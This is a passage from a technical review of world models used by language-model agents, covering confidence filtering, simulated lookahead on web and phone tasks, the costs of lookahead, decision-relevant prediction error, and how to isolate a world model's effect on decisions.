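Builders can detect this bias by measuring calibration on the actions the agent takes. This requires no extra data collection, because the agent already sees the outcome of each one. Builders need to repeat the measurement whenever they change the planner or the number of candidates. A second world model could also estimate the value of the chosen action. If its errors are independent of the first model's, they didn't influence the choice and so don't add this bias.

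### Acting on the confidence

WorldEvolver shows the agent only confident predictions, a method Zhang and colleagues call selective foresight. The agent drafts an action and the world model predicts its result. If $q$ is above a threshold, the agent sees the prediction and can revise the action. Otherwise it decides without the prediction. The thresholds are very high, around 0.99999, as expected given that averaging over tokens pushes $q$ towards 1. Zhang and colleagues set them using a separate test of prediction accuracy rather than the planning results.

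The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent solved in at least one of five attempts, averaged over two ways of prompting it. Gemma is an open model with 26 billion parameters.

| Agent and environment | No world model | WorldEvolver without the filter | WorldEvolver with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 43.3 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.6 | 44.0 | 48.9 |
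| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 62.8 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

The filter helped in all eight underlying comparisons, but in three of them only by a single task. Only Gemma on ScienceWorld did much better with the filtered world model than with no world model, and even there the uncertainty intervals overlap. For GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld, the filter mainly undid the harm caused by the unfiltered world model.

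It is also unclear whether choosing predictions by confidence was what helped. Gemma's ALFWorld runs totaled at most 20,100 steps, and the agent saw a prediction on about 17,900, so the filter hid at most about 11% of predictions. On ScienceWorld it hid at most 15% or 19%, depending on the prompt. If predictions are often distracting, hiding the same number at random might have helped too. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this simple placebo control.

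Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether confidence identifies good decisions. On 3,000 recorded steps in phone apps, an evaluator looked at screens predicted by Code2World and could replace the agent's first choice of action. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the evaluator, 366 replacements changed whether the action matched the one a person had taken. The share of matching actions rose by 2.5 percentage points, which implies that about 220 of these replacements helped and about 145 did harm. A signal that blocked all the harmful replacements and none of the helpful ones would have raised the gain to about 7 points.

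They tried several signals. The AUROC here is the chance that a helpful replacement scores higher than a harmful one.

| Signal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as evaluator | Claude Opus 4.8 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| World model's likelihood for the new action's screen | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| World model's confidence in that screen | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| The same confidence, minus that for the first choice | 0.58 | 0.53 |
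| Spread of likelihoods across the candidate actions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent's own confidence | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Predicted screen's visual similarity to the real one, minus that for the first choice | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that no signal available before the agent acts was consistently informative across their evaluators, which included two Claude models and a smaller Qwen model. Likelihood beat chance with both Claude models but would still misorder about four pairs in ten. The agent's confidence is weakly informative, but in reverse, since replacements were more likely to help when the agent was less sure. Visual similarity does much better, but it uses the screen that followed the person's action. The agent doesn't have that screen when it decides, and the comparison partly reveals the right answer.

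A good signal helps only if the agent also has a good alternative action. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, found that phone agents are often overconfident and put most of their probability on one action. The candidate actions they propose then differ little, so checking them against predicted screens afterwards brought limited gains.

When confidence is low, the agent can also gather information. Kumar and colleagues let agents query the world model about the present state as well as the future. In ALFWorld, an agent can query an object's location and get a list of possible places, ranked by probability. Each time the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the model sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. Agents with access to these probabilities performed better when part of the state was hidden. This shows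 that good probabilities are useful, but Kumar and colleagues wrote the update rules by hand for each game, so the result doesn't show whether a learned model can supply them.

Whether the agent should check before clicking depends on how much a mistake would cost as well as how likely it is. If opening the payment settings takes time worth €1 and an unwanted ticket costs €400, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unwanted purchase is above 0.25%. Testing whether a model's confidence is reliable at that level would take well over a thousand similar clicks, because even 1,200 without a purchase would only just rule out a higher rate. It is simpler to have the agent check before every click that can spend money.

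## Choosing actions by simulated lookahead

A rule such as "check before every purchase" covers only the dangers that someone thought of beforehand. For its other clicks, an agent can use lookahead, which takes five steps:

1. The policy proposes $K$ actions for the current page.
2. The world model predicts the result of each one.
3. To look further ahead, the policy picks a next action on each predicted page and the world model predicts again, until every rollout is $D$ steps long.
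4. The evaluator scores each rollout against the task.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best rollout, reads the real page that follows, and starts again from step 1.

The cost depends mainly on step 3. If the policy proposes $K$ actions on every predicted page, the rollouts form a full tree, and choosing one real action takes

$$K + K^2 + \cdots + K^D = \frac{K(K^D - 1)}{K - 1}$$

predictions. If the policy continues each candidate with just one action at a time, $KD$ predictions are enough.

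| Depth $D$, with $K = 3$ | Predictions per real action, full tree | Predictions per real action, single continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 |
| 5 | 363 | 15 |

Trace2Env's predictions for the fifteen-click booking cost almost $18 at depth 1. At depth 3, they would cost $53 with single continuations and $228 with a full tree. These figures exclude policy and evaluator calls. If one policy call proposes all three actions and the evaluator scores only complete rollouts, the full tree at depth 3 also needs 13 policy calls and 27 evaluator calls per click.

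Simulating a single continuation takes little compute, but it scores each candidate on only one follow-up. A good first action such as "Payment settings" gets a low score if the policy happens to follow it with a pointless click. A full tree scores each candidate by its best follow-up, but the chosen action then has the highest of 27 scores instead of the highest of 3. This raises the average overestimate of its value from about $0.85\sigma$ to $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of independent, normally distributed errors.

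### The first web agents

The two web agents of late 2024, WebDreamer from Gu and colleagues and WMA ("world-model-augmented") from Chae and colleagues, both work this way. Both look only one step ahead and use a language model as the evaluator. WebDreamer first discards candidate actions that look irrelevant, then simulates the rest. Its evaluator rates each outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages over several simulations and ratings.

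Chae and colleagues first tested whether knowing the outcomes of actions would help language models choose between them. They gave the models a web page and ten candidate actions, one of which was right. GPT-4o picked the right one 53% of the time from the current page alone, and 73% of the time when it also had the real next page for each candidate. The 20-point gain is a rough estimate of how much perfect one-step predictions could have helped that model, provided that the right action is always among the candidates.

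In the 2025 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues compared several world models inside WebDreamer on three benchmarks. VisualWebArena uses simulated sites and tasks that require looking at images, while the other two use live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| World model | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
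| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Dreamer-7B, trained | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With the small prompted model, the agent completed fewer tasks on two of the three benchmarks than with no world model, by one task each. A weak simulator can therefore cancel the benefit of lookahead, but a difference this small is not evidence of serious harm. Training the same small model on 3.1 million examples from randomly explored web pages recovered most of the gain seen with GPT-4o.

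An agent that searched by trying actions for real completed 26.2% of VisualWebArena tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer. But it took 749 to 972 seconds per task, depending on the site, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer and 68 to 88 for the agent without lookahead. WMA ran 5.3 times as fast as a tree-search agent and cost less than a sixth as much.

Later researchers kept the basic loop but changed some of its parts. They also applied it to phones and software tools, and let agents decide when to simulate.

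### How many candidates

Lookahead can't pick an action that the policy never proposed. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, Xu and colleagues measured this limit on recorded phone tasks. The first choice of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was right on 66.6% of steps, and at least one of three sampled actions was right on 69.6%. If the samples had been independent, the second figure would have been about 96%. Because the model mostly proposed the same action again, a perfect evaluator could have raised accuracy by only three points, and the best world model raised it by one.

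GPT-5.4's first choice was right at 70.4% of steps, and at least one of its three samples was right at 75.2%, which is the limit for choosing among them. With predicted screens, it reached 74.7%. Gemini 3 Flash matched its own limit exactly, both overall and on each of the three parts of the test. This result needs to be replicated, because it would require the model to pick a correct sample almost every time there was one.

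Sampling more candidate actions raises the limit on accuracy. As the number of candidates increased to 16, accuracy kept rising when the evaluator used predicted screens, but not when it used text descriptions, because the descriptions of similar actions became hard to tell apart.

The world model can instead predict what every element on the screen does before the policy proposes any actions. On another set of recorded phone tasks, with about 35 elements per screen, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.4%. A perfect choice among nine sampled actions would have reached 66.0%. However, the method used about 55 times as many tokens as acting without lookahead. Some of the world model's training data also came from the same dataset, so the gain may be smaller in unfamiliar apps.

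### How far to look

Looking further ahead shows more of an action's consequences but relies on less accurate predictions. In the first version of their paper, Gu and colleagues tried depths of one to three on 100 shopping tasks. The benefit shrank at depth 3, and when the world model described the changes to a page, the agent did worse than with no lookahead. These descriptions don't list the buttons on the predicted page, so the policy tended to choose buttons that didn't exist as it continued. Predicting the page's HTML or accessibility tree reduced this problem but used more tokens.

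The best depth may differ from step to step. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose a depth, which can be zero, before each action. The policy and the world model then produce a single rollout of that depth, and the agent checks it for problems before deciding what to do, without comparing candidates.

One version of the agent chooses the depth by prompting and another learns to choose it. Recorded expert sessions show the right action $a^*_t$ but not how far ahead to look, so Liu and colleagues created a label for each step:

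$$d_t = \arg\max_{0 \le d \le d_{\max}} \big[\log p(a^*_t \mid o_t, \hat{\tau}^{(d)}_t) - \lambda d\big].$$

Here $\hat{\tau}^{(d)}_t$ is a rollout of $d$ steps and $\lambda$ is the penalty per step. The label is the depth that makes the expert's action most likely, after subtracting the penalty. These rollouts follow the expert's actions, so even one predicted step can reveal the expert's action, whereas in use the rollout follows the policy's guesses. Reinforcement learning in the real environment can then correct the labels, with a reward that also subtracts a penalty for every predicted step.

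On the household chores of ALFWorld, success with a fixed depth was highest at three steps, then fell as the predictions became less accurate. The adaptive agent did better than the fixed depths, using about a quarter of the extra tokens needed to always look five steps ahead. It also beat an agent that chose depths at random. Choosing the depth therefore seems to help, although the median decision still took 14 seconds.

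The source of the overall gain is less clear. The trained agent completed 88.6% of the chores, while an agent that only imitated the expert sessions completed 70.7%. With lookahead but no reinforcement learning, the agent completed 71.4%, one more chore than the imitator. Much of the gain may therefore come from reinforcement learning, which gave the agent practice in the real game.

### Text or images

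Xu and colleagues also tested which form of prediction helps phone agents most. On AndroidWorld, each agent proposed three actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and Gemini 3 Flash chose which action to take. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. M3A and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 are frameworks that turn a language model into a phone agent, and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 already includes more reasoning and self-checking than M3A.

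| Agent | No world model | Description of the change | Description of the whole screen | Screen rendered from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, M3A | 40.1 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, M3A | 50.9 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, M3A | 50.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4, M3A | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 51.9 | 51.1 |

Text did better than rendered screens on AndroidWorld, whereas rendered screens had done better on the recorded tasks. A likely reason is that AndroidWorld's apps, unlike the recorded tasks, don't resemble the world model's training data. A rendered screen must specify many details, and more of them will be wrong in an unfamiliar app. Tasks that involved typing or editing text suffered most. Image generators were the least practical option because they took hundreds of times as long as the code models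 and usually lowered accuracy on the recorded tasks.

Adding lookahead can lower the success of an agent that already works well. The last row shows that every kind of prediction did so for Mobile-Agent-v3.5. Xu and colleagues explain that the agent had often already proposed the right action, and a wrong prediction then made that action look bad.

Lookahead also increases token use and run time. With descriptions of changes, GPT-5.4 used 22 times as many tokens per task and took about five times as long. With rendered screens, it used 103 times as many tokens and took about fourteen times as long.

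### When to simulate

An agent can use fewer tokens by simulating only when it is unsure. In another test by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B chose an action, read a prediction of the next screen and could then revise its choice. Doing this at every step gave 57.1% accuracy. Doing it only at steps where the agent's probability was spread over several actions, about one in eight, gave 61.3% and used almost no more tokens than acting without lookahead. Simulating at every step was probably less accurate because the agent sometimes replaced a good choice with a worse one.

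Another option is to offer the simulator as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, navigating a building, controlling a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The call rate below is the share of attempts in which the agent used the simulator at least once, and all figures are percentages.

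| Agent | Call rate when optional | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with forced simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 35 | 27 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
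| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 | 24 |

Access to the simulator lowered success for six of the nine agents. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it and most other models used it less than 2% of the time. Accuracy on these questions barely changed.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare attempts with and without the simulator to find out what went wrong. In the interactive tasks, agents most often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. They also misread the simulated outcomes. On the image questions, they tended to make vague requests, get ambiguous videos and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

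The forced condition looks worst, but the comparison was unfair because simulated and real actions shared a limit of 15 turns. An agent that simulated before every action had at most seven real ones. GPT-4o-mini used an average of 12 of its 14 turns to simulate, which left it little chance of finishing a task. The limit matters less for the optional condition, where GPT-4o simulated only about once every three attempts. These models are now old, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

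### Agents that call tools

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested lookahead on 24 tasks that require tools from two or three different services. The plain agent makes a real call, reads the response and decides what to do next. The agents with a world model first plan the whole task using predicted responses, then execute the plan without revising it. The table compares the plain agent's scores with the best result from any of six combinations of planning method and world model. The overall score averages a language-model judge's ratings of task completion, tool selection and planning. All scores are out of 100.

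| Measure | gpt-oss-120b, plain | gpt-oss-120b, best with world model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | Claude Sonnet 4.6, best with world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 36.1 | 44.8 | 56.6 | 52.1 |
| Fulfilment of the task's requirements | 46.8 | 38.5 | 66.6 | 51.0 |
| Overall score including efficiency | 36.8 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

World models raised the overall score of the weaker planner, gpt-oss-120b, mostly by improving its choice of tools and parameters. With the stronger planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plain agent scored best overall. The plain agent also fulfilled more of the task's requirements with both planners, perhaps because it could react to real responses. The experiment did not include an agent that uses a world model but also looks at the real response after every call, as WebDreamer does. Such an agent might keep both advantages.

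The last row shows an efficiency score, which rewards agents for making successful calls and for making few calls. Claude's plain agent made 30 calls per task, which would matter if calls were slow or expensive. But the score also rewards doing too little. One agent got a perfect score with an average of 1.1 calls per task, although every task needed at least two services.

### Actions that cannot be undone

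Simulated lookahead is most attractive when mistakes can't be undone, because it takes fewer real actions than tree search. On VisualWebArena, the tree-search agent took 10 to 14 real actions per task, while WebDreamer, which uses simulated lookahead, took 4 or 5.

An agent without lookahead also executes only one action at a time, so lookahead doesn't automatically improve on it. Lookahead prevents an unwanted purchase only if the world model predicts the purchase, the evaluator rejects it, and the policy has proposed a better action. If the model predicts 80% of unwanted purchases and the evaluator rejects 90% of those, lookahead prevents at most 72% of unwanted purchases.

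The experiments above provide little evidence that this works in practice. They measure completed tasks without reporting harmful actions separately, and Ganapavarapu and Patel leave destructive tools to future work. The closest evidence comes from two of the games used by Qian and colleagues, where some mistakes can't be undone. Falling through the ice ends the attempt, and a Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there. With access to the exact simulator, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, or about eight and five more successes in 64 attempts at each game. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell from 61% to 45% on the lake, and the average over all nine agents stayed at 60%.

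A direct test would put irreversible actions, such as a one-click purchase, into a website that the experimenter can reset, and compare how often agents trigger them with and without lookahead. The test should also measure completed tasks, because an agent that does almost nothing would also avoid unwanted purchases.

These comparisons all test a whole pipeline, and the world model is only one part of it. In the phone experiments, Gemini 3 Flash helped choose the action only when there was a world model. In ALFWorld, prompting the agent to look ahead raised success from 19.3% to 41.4%, but Liu and colleagues reached 36.4% with similar computation by having the agent choose among several candidates without predictions. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore possible without a world model. Showing that the predictions produced the rest would require a comparison with an otherwise identical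 agent whose predictions were missing or scrambled.

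## Finding which prediction errors change the decision

An evaluator that reads every prediction may still base its choice on only a small part of each one. Suppose the page after "Continue" contains 20 facts, of which eight concern advertisements and one is whether the order went through. If one world model gets only the eight advertisement facts wrong and another gets only the order wrong, their error rates are 40% and 5%. The second model has a much lower average error, but an agent using it may buy a second ticket, while the first model's errors do no harm if the evaluator ignores advertisements.

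The usual training loss has the same bias because it weights all tokens equally. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found a similar problem in control tasks, where a model's one-step likelihood did not always correlate with the agent's performance.

### Value equivalence

A planner that compares actions by value doesn't need the next state itself. It needs the expected reward plus the value of what follows. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, this is the Bellman update,

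$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the environment produces the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Using a world model in place of the environment gives another update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment if the two updates agree for every policy and value function that the planner uses.

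Suppose the order has gone through but the page shows no confirmation. Clicking "Continue" again has a value of 0, because the customer would then have two tickets. Opening "My bookings" has a value of 0.9. The model that predicts the wrong advertisements gets both values right. The other model predicts that the second click buys the first ticket, so its value for that click is far too high.

Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on what the agent will use it for. Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring a model to work for more policies and value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models, until only an exact model remains. They also show that fitting a model by maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In three small control problems, models trained for value equivalence produced better policies than models trained for likelihood,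 especially when they had little capacity.

A web agent's evaluator is usually a language model that reads the whole prediction, so an incorrectly predicted advertisement might distract it. The equivalence has to hold for the evaluator the agent uses.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent in ALFWorld can choose actions using a world model's predictions instead of the real results. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and a critic trained to estimate the chance of eventual success rated the result of each. The agent completed 70.4% of tasks when the critic rated the real results, 66.4% when it rated a trained world model's predictions, and 56.9% when the agent instead took the most common of the four proposals. Using the predictions therefore provided 9.5 of the 13.5 percentage points gained by using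 the real results.

They did so even though many were inexact. When an action revealed objects the agent had not yet seen, only 26% of predictions matched the real text, compared with 99.7% when the result followed from earlier observations. Removing the new objects from the real results lowered success to 59.1%, so the objects did matter. An imperfect guess about what is in a cupboard apparently still helps the agent choose which cupboard to open, even though it counts as a failure under exact match.

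### Moving the error while keeping its total fixed

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, directly tested the effect of an error's location. Their environment is an 8-by-8 grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve variables describe the environment's state, of which six are relevant: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a fixed colour, a light that switches at every step, and the coordinates of two moving objects that have no effect on the task.

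To measure error, they compare a ten-step rollout with what the same actions really do from the same starting state. Decision-relevant prediction error is then

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\bigg],$$

where $H$ is 10, $s_{t,j}$ is the real value of variable $j$ at step $t$, and $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ is the predicted value. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and are zero for irrelevant variables. Giving all twelve variables equal weight produces the total error instead.

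Wang and colleagues obtained the weights by solving the game exactly and measuring how much the best achievable value changes when one variable changes. For example, the agent's horizontal position received a weight of 0.29 and the door received 0.10. Giving the six relevant variables equal weight worked just as well.

They then built 48 world models from the true rules of the game, adding a chosen amount of random noise to the relevant variables and a separate amount to the irrelevant ones. By increasing one kind of noise and reducing the other, they could shift error between the relevant and irrelevant variables while keeping the total almost constant. They used every model with the same planner, a full-tree lookahead four moves deep.

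| Noise added to the model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables, moderate | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables, heavy | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| Relevant variables only | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |

The second and fourth models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The third model has more than thirteen times the total error of the fifth and still plans as well as a perfect model.

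Across these 48 models and seven trained ones, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. The second correlation is less impressive than it looks because, in the 48 constructed models, the amount of noise on the relevant variables determines both the decision-relevant error and the success rate, and there are only eight such amounts. The planner also reads only the relevant variables, so errors elsewhere could not affect its plans. The experiment still shows that models with similar total error can differ greatly in planning success.

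Small errors in relevant variables can also be harmless. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so success stayed at 97% under light noise and fell only when predictions began to land in the wrong cell. Similarly, predicting a fare of 399 euros instead of 400 matters only if the customer's limit lies between the two.

### When the task changes

In a second task, the fixed colour determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell becomes a hazard that ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour, which had a total error of 0.310, with a model with noise on the switching light, which had a total error of 0.333. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the light model stayed at 97%, but the colour model fell to 82% despite its lower total error, because the location of the goal now depended on the colour.

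This result breaks a tie between the two world models, although the paper describes it as a reversal. A reversal would require a task in which the other model's errors matter. For example, if the agent had to record which advertisements appear on a booking site, the world model that gets the advertisements wrong would be useless and the one that gets the order wrong would be fine. A builder therefore can't rank world models once and use that ranking for every task.

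### Where the measure fails

Wang and colleagues knew which variables mattered because they had designed the game. When they instead estimated the weights from data, 39% to 42% of the weight went to irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding just one irrelevant variable, the fixed colour, to the six relevant ones weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables did not weaken it, but only because all six had the same amount of noise. A trained model could predict an omitted variable badly, and the measure would miss that error.

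The measure also failed to rank the seven trained models by task completion. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, predicted only the relevant variables and completed 4% of tasks, while another with an error of 0.383 completed 70%. Wang and colleagues attribute the first model's low completion rate to its rollouts drifting away from its training data.

A model's average error can be low even when it mispredicts a rare but decisive event. Wang and colleagues trained another model on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average error on whether the agent was carrying the key was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a much better model. But at the moment of pickup, it predicted only 0.19 for carrying the key, and the simulated door opened only above 0.5. The planner therefore never found a route through the door, and the agent completed no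 tasks.

### Scoring the choice itself

A builder who can't list the relevant facts can instead test whether the world model's errors change the agent's choices. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for Microsoft Office in *Computer-Using World Model*. They gave an agent either the real next screen or the world model's description of what would change, and counted how often it chose the same next action in both cases. For GPT-4.1-mini, training the world model raised agreement from 49.9% to 56.4%. Agreement doesn't show whether a changed action is worse, since the action chosen from the real screen may itself be wrong. The agent may also choose differently when it sees the same screen twice, so the agreement rate should be compared with how often the agent repeats its choice on an identical screen.

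Regret measures the quality of the choice. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for games and simulated robots, gives a world model five action sequences whose real rewards are already known. The model predicts the reward of each, and the score depends on the sequence it rates highest:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of the chosen sequence}}{\text{best reward} - \text{reward of a random sequence}}.$$

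In one robot task, the best sequence earns 620, the next best 272 and the random one 33. Choosing the second-best sequence gives a regret of 0.59, even though it ranks second of five. A web version would need recordings of several actions from the same page, but ordinary logs contain only the action the agent took.

### Training predictions to tell actions apart

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), by a team from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, builds such a dataset from existing logs. Different sessions on the WebArena sites often contain the same page followed by different actions. The team merged these pages to get 7,730 decision points, each with at least two actions and their real results. From these, it built 30,920 pairs, each containing the pages that followed two different actions.

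The world model reads the current page, the task, the history and one of the two actions, then writes a prediction $\hat{z}$ in whatever words it likes. A judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, sees only $\hat{z}$ and the two real next pages in random order, and has to pick the page that $\hat{z}$ describes. The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{match}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge picks the page that really followed the action} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

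A smaller reward encourages the right output format. Reinforcement learning then favours predictions that let the judge succeed. Predicting text that fits both pages equally well, such as the site's menu, adds nothing to the reward.

In one example, the agent opens a list of forums on a page for writing a post. The trained model predicted that the list would expand. WebDreamer's model predicted that the post would be submitted, a mistake that could make an agent avoid a harmless click. WebWorld's model wrote out the page at length, mostly repeating what was already there.

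The judge picked the right page for 80.8% of the new model's predictions, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's model and 70.2% for WebWorld's. Guessing gives 50%. The lead over WebDreamer shrank from 6.3 points to 4.4 with GPT-4o as the judge and to 3.2 with Llama 3.1, so part of the lead seems specific to the judge used in training. The test pages also came from the same sites as the training pages. A model trained on the same data to write full pages scored 47.8%, down from 62.9% before that training, so it is a weak baseline for judging the new objective.

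The team then tested whether the predictions help an evaluator choose between actions. Each case in WebPRMBench has one preferred action and four rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the evaluator ranked the preferred action above all four rejected ones.

| Evaluator | No predictions | WebWorld's predictions | Discriminative model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 26.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 |
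| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 42.8 | 51.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to rank actions | 55.8 | 67.6 | 72.7 |

The comparison between the two world models is more reliable than the comparison with no predictions, because the figures without predictions come from an earlier paper. With the trained evaluator, the new model led by an average of five points across four sources of tasks, and about four-fifths of that lead came from Mind2Web. It led by 16 points on Mind2Web and by 3 to 4 on WebArena and AssistantBench, but trailed by 2 on WorkArena, a set of office software tasks.

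On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, GPT-4o completed 13.9% when it proposed one action at a time and 21.8% when it chose among five proposals. Adding the world model's predictions raised the second figure to 28.5%, or 11 more tasks, which could be partly chance. The test did not compare these predictions with another world model's, so it can't show that discriminative training caused the improvement.

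The objective can also give full reward to a prediction that doesn't state whether the card was charged. Mentioning the checkout is enough to tell "Continue" from "Payment settings", because both possible results of "Continue" differ from the settings page. Adding matched pairs like those that test for hidden state would help if the history shows which result will follow.

### An audit of the decisive facts

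On a website, a person can usually list the facts that would reverse a choice. A short list for the booking agent might look like this.

| Fact to score | Choice it could reverse | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the action executes at all | Try another action or move on | The site's response to the real click |
| Whether the order went through | Click again or stop | The test site's order records |
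| Whether the click spends money | Click or check the payment settings first | The test site's payment records |
| Whether the date and passenger are right | Continue or go back | The fields on the real page |
| Whether the total is within the customer's limit | Buy or keep searching | The real total and the request |

An agent could help draw up this list. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the policy writes open questions whose answers could change its next action, and these questions become training targets. The builder can check each fact on the list by editing it in a real next page and rerunning the evaluator. If the choice never changes, the evaluator isn't using the fact, and predicting it better won't help. If changing an advertisement alters the choice, either the evaluator needs fixing or advertisements belong on the list.

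The builder should score each fact separately and report false negatives and false positives separately, because failing to predict a purchase does far more harm than predicting one that doesn't happen. Purchases are also rare, so the builder should collect extra examples of them instead of sampling clicks at random.

Whether false successes or false failures do more damage depends on the environment. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, replayed 9,216 simulated WebShop attempts in the real test shop and found that the simulator had given the wrong outcome in 4.4% to 14.0% of them, depending on the policy. Most of these errors were false successes, in which the simulator accepted a purchase that the shop scored as a failure. In ALFWorld, false failures outnumbered false successes 97 to 45.

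Mao and colleagues also measured how much the errors distorted training. The policy learns from how each attempt scores relative to others at the same task, so if all eight simulated attempts succeed and all eight fail in the real shop, the relative scores don't change even though every label is wrong. Correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the distortion in WebShop.

When only a limited number of real checks are possible, it may be more useful to check the attempts whose corrected labels would probably change the relative scores most. In one comparison, the policy completed 62.0% of 500 tasks after training with checks chosen this way, compared with 58.2% when the checks went to the attempts most likely to be mislabelled and 55.0% when they were chosen at random.

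## Isolating the model's causal effect on decisions

A world model can predict every decisive fact correctly without changing the agent's decisions. If the booking agent has already inferred from its history that the order went through, it won't click "Continue" again, whatever the world model predicts.

The effect of the predictions is the difference in task success between two agents that are identical except for the information in the predictions they read. Let $Y_i(n)$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ when its evaluator reads notes of type $n$ about the candidate actions, and 0 if it fails. The effect is

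$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(\text{prediction}) - Y_i(\text{placebo})\,\big],$$

where a placebo is a note with the same form as a prediction but without its information. The policy, the evaluator, the number of candidates and the amount of computation stay the same.

Many experimenters delete the simulator instead, as Gu and colleagues and Chae and colleagues did for the first web agents. But this removes more than the predictions. The evaluator has less text to read about each candidate. The agent spends less computation on each choice and loses the chance to think about an action while writing a prediction. It also loses reminders of what it has already seen. A prediction for "My bookings" might mention a paid flight only because the agent saw the payment go through four pages earlier. The extra text, the extra computation or the reminder could prevent a second purchase even if the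 model predicted nothing new.

The gain from adding a simulator therefore has two parts:

$$\text{prediction} - \text{no note} = (\text{placebo} - \text{no note}) + (\text{prediction} - \text{placebo}).$$

Someone deciding whether to turn on lookahead needs to know the total. But if most of the total comes from the first bracket, a cheaper note would work almost as well, and training a more accurate world model would waste money.

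### A ladder of controls

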